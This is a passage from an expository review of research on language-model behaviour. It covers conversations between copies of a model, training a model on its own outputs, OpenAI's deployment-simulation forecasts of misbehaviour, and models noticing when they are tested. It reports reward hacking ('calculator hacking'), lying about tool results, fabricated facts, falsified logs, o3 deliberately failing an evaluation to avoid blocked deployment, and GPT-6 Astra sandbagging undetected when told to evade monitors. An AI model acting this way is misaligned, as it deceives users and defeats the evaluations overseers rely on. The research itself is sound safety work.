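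$$\frac{d^2}{W} = 1 + \frac{D}{W}$$

where D is the average squared distance from the first model's centre to the other model's endpoints. Since D cannot be negative, no model could have scored below one. The more informative ratio is D/W, which an appendix also reports. It was below one for Grok, Nvidia's Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus. For these four, Gemini Flash's endpoints were closer to the model's centre, on average, than its own endpoints were.

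In another check, grouping the endpoints by model fitted them better than grouping them by topic. Chance would rarely produce that result, but the clusters were weak (0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1). This is modest evidence that the models develop recognisable styles of debate, though each model's endpoints cover a broad region.

To measure influence in mixed play, Ko and Geiping compared where a model ended with a partner and where it ended alone:

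$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A \rVert^2}$$

Here s_A and s_B are the endpoints of models A and B in self-play, and m_A is A's endpoint when it debates B. A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's self-play endpoint, and 1 means it moved the full distance. The table gives each model's average value and how much the variation across topics in its self-play conversations changed from the first turn to the last.

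| Model | Movement towards partner (α) | Change in spread across topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | +49% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | −13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | −37% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | +48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | −40% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 | +51% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | +31% |

A strict definition of an attractor requires a model's conversations on different topics to become more alike. Only three models met this requirement. The other models' conversations drifted in a typical direction, but those on different topics grew further apart.

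Mixed play brought partners' endpoints 23.6% closer together on average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Partners often influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku moved least, and most of its partners moved much further towards it than it did towards them. Ko and Geiping say that Haiku dominated every partner, but its lead over Qwen was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1 nano's place at the bottom of the table is also uncertain, because it debated only GPT-4o mini.

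Some movement would appear in these figures even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end far from its average position, its next debate would probably end nearer that average, and part of that shift would count as movement towards the partner. The size of this effect depends on how much repeated debates on one topic vary, and the experimenters repeated only some debates.

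The debate transcripts offer more direct evidence of influence. A judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. In self-play, Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than any other model did (0.33 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.12 for Qwen). The models that debated Haiku also did this more than when they debated themselves. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

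### Why do conversations settle?

On one account, a conversation amplifies a small bias from training. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the process to a game of Chinese whispers played with AI art, which tends to end in caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of the argument, each copy returns a slightly more intense version of its partner's positive tendencies. If each reply moved the conversation 5% of the remaining distance towards effusive gratitude, a single reply would look ordinary, but 30 replies would cover 79% of the distance.

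This account predicts a gradual drift that grows with the number of turns and with the freedom the instructions allow. Opus 4's conversations fit it well, since they moved through gratitude before reaching bliss, and ended before bliss when the copies could leave. The telephone-game chains also fit, and they show that drift can build up without any history in the context. But bias does not always grow to an extreme. When Ko and Geiping's agents had neutral roles, their opinions levelled off at a position typical of each model.

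Another explanation starts with the assistant's character. In a 2025 essay, nost argued that developers never fully define the assistant, so the model fills in the rest from its training text. Ko and Geiping suggest that without a human partner, this character settles into whichever mode training reinforced most. If so, we'd expect conversations to end in text that is still meaningful, and the endings to differ between models and change when a copy of the model plays a different character.

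There is evidence for all of these. Successive Claude models ended their conversations differently, and GPT-4o adopted a mystical style when its partner used one. In the informal tests, the researcher also asked one copy to play a human user. Grok's conversations turned to fantasy football, video games and beer recipes, while Claude invented ways to leave, such as closing the browser tab. But almost any ending can be attributed to character afterwards, which weakens this account. A convincing test would measure the character independently and use that to predict the ending before the conversation began.

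An experimenter compared Google's Gemma 4 31B with a copy whose weights someone else had edited to suppress refusals, in conversations of up to 50 turns. Given complete freedom, both versions tended to end in loops of farewells and bliss, so a strong tendency to refuse isn't necessary for that ending. The transcripts still differed enough for a simple classifier based on word frequencies to identify the version 80% of the time. When the opening message invited the models to scheme, deceive or harm, the ordinary model raised safety concerns and the edited one discussed how to take over the world. The edit may have changed more than refusals, so we can't attribute every difference to the weaker tendency to refuse.

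Long self-conversations may also push a chat model off its training distribution until it repeats itself like a base model, as the researcher who ran the tests across many models suspected. If so, repetition should be worst in models with little assistant training and should fade as that training continues. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a direct check because its developers release versions saved at many points in training.

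When two copies of an OLMo model talked to each other early in fine-tuning on example answers, they repeated lists of safety rules. Later in that stage they discussed real topics, but by step 6,000 both copies in every conversation were exchanging the same paragraphs word for word. After preference training, the conversations became varied, with programming tutorials and fantasy stories. The richest discussions, on subjects such as physics and gene editing, came early in reinforcement learning. By step 2,300 of that stage, however, four of five conversations had turned into sparse, Zen-like text.

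Training eventually reduced verbatim repetition, as this account predicts, but the decline was uneven and a new pattern appeared near the end. The evidence is also noisy. A reader measured repetition by how much the transcript files compressed, and four files from a single early checkpoint shrank by factors ranging from 17 to 54.

Repetition may also explain how an ending becomes permanent. In another informal test, someone fed the output of SmolLM-135M, a very small model, back to it for 100,000 tokens. With a context of 64 tokens, the model kept escaping its loops, but with 256 it had collapsed into near-certain repetition by token 15,000, apparently because a longer record of a pattern made the pattern harder to leave.

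These accounts can be combined. A trained bias towards warmth and reflection could lead Claude to spiritual themes, and the tendency to continue a pattern could then turn one spiral emoji into thousands. Repetition alone poorly explains Mythos Preview's coherent discussions about being unable to stop, or GPT-5.2's technical designs. An experimenter could separate the accounts by inserting an ordinary human message halfway through a conversation and seeing how quickly, and in what form, the old pattern returned, but none of these experiments did so.

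### Training a model on its own outputs

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so any drift disappears when a new chat begins. But if developers train a model on its own outputs, a tendency could grow from one generation to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone they call "bliss". An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.

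Roe and colleagues first trained a model on examples of a trait. This model then answered open-ended requests for advice, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers. They repeated this cycle, using another model to score each generation's answers for the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, from the fourth cycle on, its score rose at least 15 points above its level in the first trained model.

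Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, bliss stayed about constant for 20 cycles. Superstitious optimism grew when the experimenters started from 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When they repeated the 24-example run ten times from the same first model with new random seeds, the growth never recurred. In a version of the experiment that trained on free-form documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and this growth usually made the text less coherent. The most superstitious model wrote little except lucky emoji.

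The exception was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one set of answers over another. When each cycle continued from the latest model and trained it to prefer its own answers to the original model's, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, often while the answers remained fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model.

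The earlier example of preference training shows why the starting point matters. With β equal to 1, one cycle raised the probability of answer A from 60% to 80%. Two more cycles raise it to 92% and then 97% if each starts from the previous cycle's model, but it ends at 80% every time if each cycle starts from the original model. The example assumes that the reward always favors A, as it might if users kept preferring more flattering answers.

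In these experiments, copying alone mostly preserved or weakened a model's tendencies, which grew reliably only with a repeated push in one direction. In a conversation between two copies, that push could come from each copy matching and slightly exceeding the other's enthusiasm. The experiments used small datasets, single-turn questions and only Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models, so the results could differ for training at a frontier company.

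A theoretical result seems to point the other way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases, provided that learning from examples in the context approximates Bayesian inference. This may conflict less than it seems to with the findings of Roe and colleagues, who added traits that the original model largely lacked and usually went back to that model in each cycle. A process that pulls each generation towards the original model's own biases would make an added trait fade, as many of theirs did. Experimenters could test the theorem more directly by tracking a bias that the original model already has, without adding a trait.

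## Can behaviour in real use be predicted before release?

Before releasing a chat model, a developer can have it continue recent conversations between users and an older model, and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI has used this method to forecast how its GPT-5 models would behave in ChatGPT. The method usually predicted the direction of large changes, and its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming it would behave like the previous model. A clearer advantage is that replayed conversations look like ordinary use, whereas models nearly always recognise traditional tests.

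### Replaying recent conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call the method "deployment simulation". They work at OpenAI and wanted to know how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, including kinds of use that hand-picked test prompts miss. The simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
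2. The candidate model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. A grader model applies these prompts, and the share of replies it flags becomes the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

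The notation for the rate of a behaviour shows what this leaves out. Let X be the candidate model and Y the current one. The forecast for category c and the rate that it tries to predict are

$$r_c(X \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\, P_X(c \mid h), \qquad r_c(X) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_X}\, P_X(c \mid h)$$

A conversation opening, h, is everything up to the user's latest message. In the forecast, X replies to openings from conversations with Y, while in real use it replies to openings from its own conversations. Openings from Y often include Y's earlier replies, which are off-policy for X because X didn't write them. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would respond to X. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

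Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details before the analysis. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, Codex, other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those uses.

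The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine covered conduct such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, as well as signs of evaluation awareness. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies, so the study measures how well the simulation predicts this grader's verdicts on real replies. If the grader overlooked a kind of deception in both sets, the forecast would still look accurate.

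### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts chosen because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The set covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 cases across the three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In each case, they checked whether the method had correctly predicted a rise or a fall.

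| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation correct | Hard prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation did much better than the hard prompts on the large changes, which matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Three of the hard prompts' six misses on these changes concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the scores were all zero and could not predict whether the real rate would rise or fall. On the ten other large changes, the simulation was right in nine cases and the hard prompts in seven. This lead is smaller, but a test that stays at zero while the real rate rises more than fivefold has a serious weakness.

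The simulation can also cover behaviours for which nobody has collected hard prompts. Across all 20 categories, it correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

Scores on hard prompts can also mislead when acceptable responses are marked as unsafe. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety score on prompts about hate fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A replay of real traffic would include such requests at about their normal frequency, but it would still need a grader that recognised them as acceptable.

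### How often will it happen?

The simulation directly estimates how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, which a test on hard prompts does not. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7.

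Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, and the common ones mostly stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates, and the median error was about 1.5 for both.

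The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

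The method worked best for lying about tools, where it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. For fabricated facts, its forecast was worse than having none, because it predicted that the rate would halve and the rate rose.

Before they saw the results, Williams and colleagues publicly registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast p by

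$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

where K is the number of real replies that showed the behaviour, out of N. This is the average surprise of the real outcomes under the forecast, so a lower score is better. For each category they subtracted the no-change score from the simulation's score. If neither method were better, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs and asks how often the average favours the simulation at least as much as the real one did. The answer was 66% (p = 0.66), which gives no support to the hypothesis.

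The failed test doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the average depends heavily on a few common behaviours. In ten-thousandths, the simulation lost 10.0 points on fabricated facts and 5.7 on calculator hacking, and gained 9.7 on lying about tools. No other category contributed more than 1.4 points either way.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change. The simulation had a smaller error than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer can't separate the categories this way before release, because nobody yet knows which rates will change. The developer could instead have picked out the categories where the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least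 1.5. There were eight of these, and in three of them (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) the real rate moved in the opposite direction to the forecast.

The simulation can get the rates wrong and still predict direction correctly, because the researchers made those predictions by comparing one simulated rate with another. If the simulation understates harassment by the same factor for both models, the error cancels out of that comparison, but it doesn't cancel when a simulated rate is compared with a real one. The simulation is therefore more trustworthy for ranking two models than for estimating how many users will see a failure.

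The history of the forecasts also affects how much weight they can bear. The team registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later it corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation, one in the estimates from hard prompts and one in a recorded rate for GPT-5.2. The p-values changed each time:

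| Version of the analysis | Against no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and in that version of the analysis neither comparison was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Williams and colleagues say that even the final result against hard prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

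OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and graded the results with another of its models. Outsiders can read the registered predictions but can't repeat the study, since the conversations are private and the company reports only overall rates. The paper openly reports its failed test and its mistakes, which makes the results more credible but doesn't replace an independent check.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

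GPT-5.1 had a new habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training through behaviour its developers did not intend. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found the habit, even though the conversations they replayed came from an earlier model that didn't have it. Nobody could have written a fixed test for calculator hacking before the release, because nobody knew to look for it.

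This is encouraging, but it is a single retrospective success, and calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study of GPT-5.1. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, from which Williams and colleagues infer that none occurred more often than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. They assume that the audit would detect any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. One common behaviour is little evidence for that assumption, and the method could miss much rarer failures altogether.

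For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of errors like this, the researchers ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

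The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the middle fraction, only the openings differ, while the model and replay software stay the same, so it measures the error from using conversations with GPT-5.2. In the last fraction, the numerator and denominator both use openings from GPT-5.4's real traffic, so any difference must come mainly from the replay environment. The two errors can cancel. For example, if the older openings halved a rate and the replay environment doubled it, the forecast would match the real rate by luck.

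The largest errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was different software for sampling replies, which they say they have since fixed. The simulation also has trouble reproducing tools such as a web browser, which calculator hacking depends on.

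The small error from older openings surprised the researchers, because an earlier experiment by Ensign and colleagues had suggested that supplying another model's replies could make a model up to four times as likely to leave a conversation. The mismatch may have been milder here because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related. Users might also bring different requests to a model with very different abilities, and its replies to old conversations would not show how it handles those requests.

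In a typical category, the real rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest differences were between models. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of this variation. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the sample ended on 31 January, nearly six weeks before the first GPT-5.4 conversations. Using more recent conversations might therefore reduce the error from the openings.

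OpenAI already reports such forecasts when it releases models. For GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 0.056% of replies might violate its harassment policy if no other safeguard intervened. OpenAI calls the procedure "still experimental" and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It also suspects that removing personal details from the replayed conversations to protect privacy makes the grader wrongly flag replies as containing fabricated facts, and that this may affect some models more than others.

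### Replaying the work of an agent

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because its actions change its environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, edit them or contact other computers, and rebuilding everything those calls depended on may be impossible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the damage that the evaluation is meant to predict.

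Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 as the candidate model. The simulator had the record of the original session, so it could return the same result for the same command. It also had a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services.

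To test realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real ending of a session with a simulated one and chose which it thought was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, which makes the result more convincing than if the judge had stayed the same.

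A simulated session can look real to a judge and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore had GPT-5.4 replay its own sessions and found that the rates of misbehaviour in the replays were "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. For GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts but doesn't compare them with what happened afterwards. Developers most need the simulator when a new model does something the old one never did, but it may be least reliable then, because the original session gives little indication of how the tools would have responded.

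The tool simulator helped OpenAI assess GPT-5.5 before release. The model seemed slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, but nearly all the misconduct was minor. For example, it acted as if existing work were its own, or started changing things when the user had only asked a question. Both models misbehaved at the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases, and neither did so at the highest level.

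By September 2026 OpenAI was using simulated work to describe the behaviour of a much more capable model, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful for comparing the models, but it is uncertain whether it also predicts the rate in real work, because the published accuracy figures come from the GPT-5 series.

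### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators have no access to recent ChatGPT traffic, but they could replay public conversations. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by giving users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies.

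Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better. That is clearly above the 50% expected from guessing, but too low to settle a close comparison.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied the public version in more detail, adding GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3. Across 19 categories, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates. About 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, close enough to distinguish a very rare failure from a common one. Testing with WildChat also revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were more than a year older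 than the model.

In the six categories of behaviour connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. The collection contains little evidence about agents' work. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations the user wrote at most two messages, and in 3% the only message was a greeting. A newer public collection with tools and long tasks would help, but OpenAI or another developer would still have to check it against private data.

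Outsiders also have trouble because companies usually hide the model's raw reasoning, which some categories depend on. For instance, a fact counts as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect varied by category, and Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

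Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, a comparison that private data would not allow. They collected each model's answers to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to check whether the answers contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios. The WildChat and Petri rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

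The two rankings may agree because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in dangerous situations. Or they may agree because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday faults, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about serious danger. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but this does not rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

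### Can models tell that they are being tested?

Besides forecasting, replayed conversations may reduce evaluation awareness, which Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

In the detection test, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a complete conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. This measures the model's ability to tell the two apart when asked. To measure its tendency to think about this unprompted, one monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is graded, rewarded or watched.

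The table gives the results that Williams and colleagues found for each kind of material.

| Material | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
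| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every traditional test as a test, including private ones it could not have found on the internet. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". It misclassified 5% of real conversations as tests, often because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

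A model recognises a test when asked much more often than it mentions one unprompted. The 26.80% average for scheming tests is also misleading, because more than half of those samples came from one scenario, about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The model mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of the samples from that scenario, but never did so in eight of the fifteen scheming tests. To judge whether awareness has distorted a result, an evaluator therefore needs the figure for that test.

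Replayed conversations were far closer to real ones than any traditional test was, but not identical. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about 54 of 299,000 real conversations and about 21 of 300,000 replayed ones. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but both rates are so low that it would hardly affect the forecasts. A more important limitation is that GPT-5.2 was replying to openings from its own conversations. A real forecast uses an older model's replies, and the study did not measure whether those make a conversation look more like a test.

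### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Awareness matters only if it affects what the model does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let m₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. The test then gives

$$m_{\text{test}} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0$$

Suppose a model recognises a test 80% of the time and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehaviour would be 1%, one-fifth of the rate in similar situations that the model took to be real. If recognising the test had no effect on behaviour, m₁ would equal m₀ and the test would be accurate no matter how often the model recognised it.

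Monitors rated how much reasoning about graders influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in scheming tests, 72.7 in reward-hacking tests and 0.08 in real conversations. These averages include samples with no such reasoning, so they differ mainly because it is so rare in real use. The ratings also depend on a monitor's interpretation of the reasoning, and a model may mention a grader without acting on it. An intervention that changes the model's awareness gives better evidence of influence.

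*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, discusses earlier research on o3, which sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". The post reports that recognising tests in this way causally affected how often o3 misbehaved. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, so this evidence is only partly independent of OpenAI.

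They also traced when the habit appeared. During a stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve o3's abilities and contained no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 had not started to call every test an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend either, because metagaming also rose in a test where o3's reasoning stayed about the same length.

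In one experiment, o3 found out that its score on an evaluation could prevent its deployment. In one version, scoring above a threshold would prevent deployment, and in the other, scoring below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to fail on purpose. The model apparently reasoned about the evaluation more when doing so could help it decide what to do.

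Later training, including safety training, had very different effects on different tests:

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Failing on purpose to avoid blocked deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In the second test, both metagaming and misbehaviour increased, so awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. A model that notices a test may still guess wrongly which answer the test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the first result is a success, because o3 may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader rather than adopted better motives.

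A participant in the online discussion *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* argued that some of o3's improvement came from learning to behave well when it recognised an alignment test, but that its safety training may also have worked for good reasons in other cases. The participant pointed out that o3 still reward hacks in real use, so the training had not removed the behaviour.

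Evidence from other companies' models is consistent with this, although it is less detailed. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activations to make it less aware of being tested. The model then mentioned a test in 0–40% of cases, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 1–9%. This is what we'd expect if recognising the test had been suppressing misbehaviour, though the adjustment could have affected more than awareness. The same source reports that Apollo Research could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being tested.

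Replaying real conversations avoids most of the cues that give a test away, but researchers still depend on the model's written reasoning to judge some of its motives. Judging motives this way is becoming harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. If such a model rarely writes that it is being tested, it may rarely notice tests, or it may notice them without saying so.

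## What can ordinary behaviour show, and what does it hide?

Ordinary behaviour can reveal habits that no test designer thought to look for. But even a large sample with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones, and researchers can't use it to tell apart two goals that lead to the same actions. They therefore also need tests that put a model in situations it rarely encounters, although these tests reveal little about how often a failure will occur in ordinary use.

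### Watching before testing

Ethology is the study of how animals behave in their natural surroundings. *Large Language Model Ethology*, a 2023 series of online posts by Feuillade-Montixi, proposed studying language models in the same way. Supporters of this approach point to Jane Goodall, who spent years living among wild chimpanzees and recording what they did. She found that chimpanzees use tools, which people had thought only humans did, and that they wage war. A controlled experiment is better for testing a specific hypothesis, but it reveals little that the experimenter wasn't looking for.

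Artificial conditions can also give the wrong answer. The biologist David Mech promoted the idea of the "alpha wolf" and later rejected it, because the dominance hierarchies of captive wolves did not appear in wild ones. Scientists once believed that humans were much better than other primates at recognising faces, but they had mostly shown the other primates human faces. Those primates turned out to be excellent at recognising the faces of their own species. Supporters of field study think it is a similar mistake to give exam questions to a base model, because it was trained to continue documents.

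Unlike Goodall, a researcher observing a language model can save the exact context and run it again with one change. Suppose a chat model explains how to start a car without its key, a request it normally refuses. The researcher can move the scene from a remote place to a city, or make the request calmer, and see which change makes the model refuse. In one informal exploration, requests that looked like real emergencies succeeded more often. Such tests are harder with a closed model, because the company may change the weights or add to the context without notice.

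LLM ethology is still more a proposal than a body of results. Feuillade-Montixi wanted to draw attention to the approach without trying to give it rigorous foundations, and found about 80% of the planned series unsatisfactory and left it unpublished.

Holtzman and colleagues make a more theoretical case for describing what a model does before trying to explain how it does it. A gap between two benchmark scores may be a sign of an unknown behaviour, but someone has to read the outputs to identify it. For example, people discovered that GPT-2 would summarise an article if they added "TL;DR", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary. Fine-tuning GPT-2 for a benchmark and recording its score would not have revealed this.

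Observation can also guide research into a network's internals. After researchers noticed that Transformer models often copied names and phrases from their context, others found the parts of the network that do the copying. This led to the discovery of related parts that continue more abstract patterns.

A catalogue of behaviours could grow forever, so Holtzman and colleagues suggest choosing the set of rules B that makes this total as small as possible:

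$$|C(B)| + \alpha\, H_D(M \mid B)$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write the rules down. The second is the average uncertainty that remains about the model's output M once we know what the rules predict, for inputs drawn from D. α sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. If α is 10,000, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down and removes half a bit of uncertainty from the average output is worth adding, because it reduces the weighted second term by 5,000 bits.

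A rule of the same length that predicts a failure occurring once in a million outputs would save only 0.2 bits in total, even if it saved 20 bits each time the failure occurred. The criterion therefore favours rules about typical behaviour and leaves out rare failures, no matter how much harm they do.

### Counting the misses

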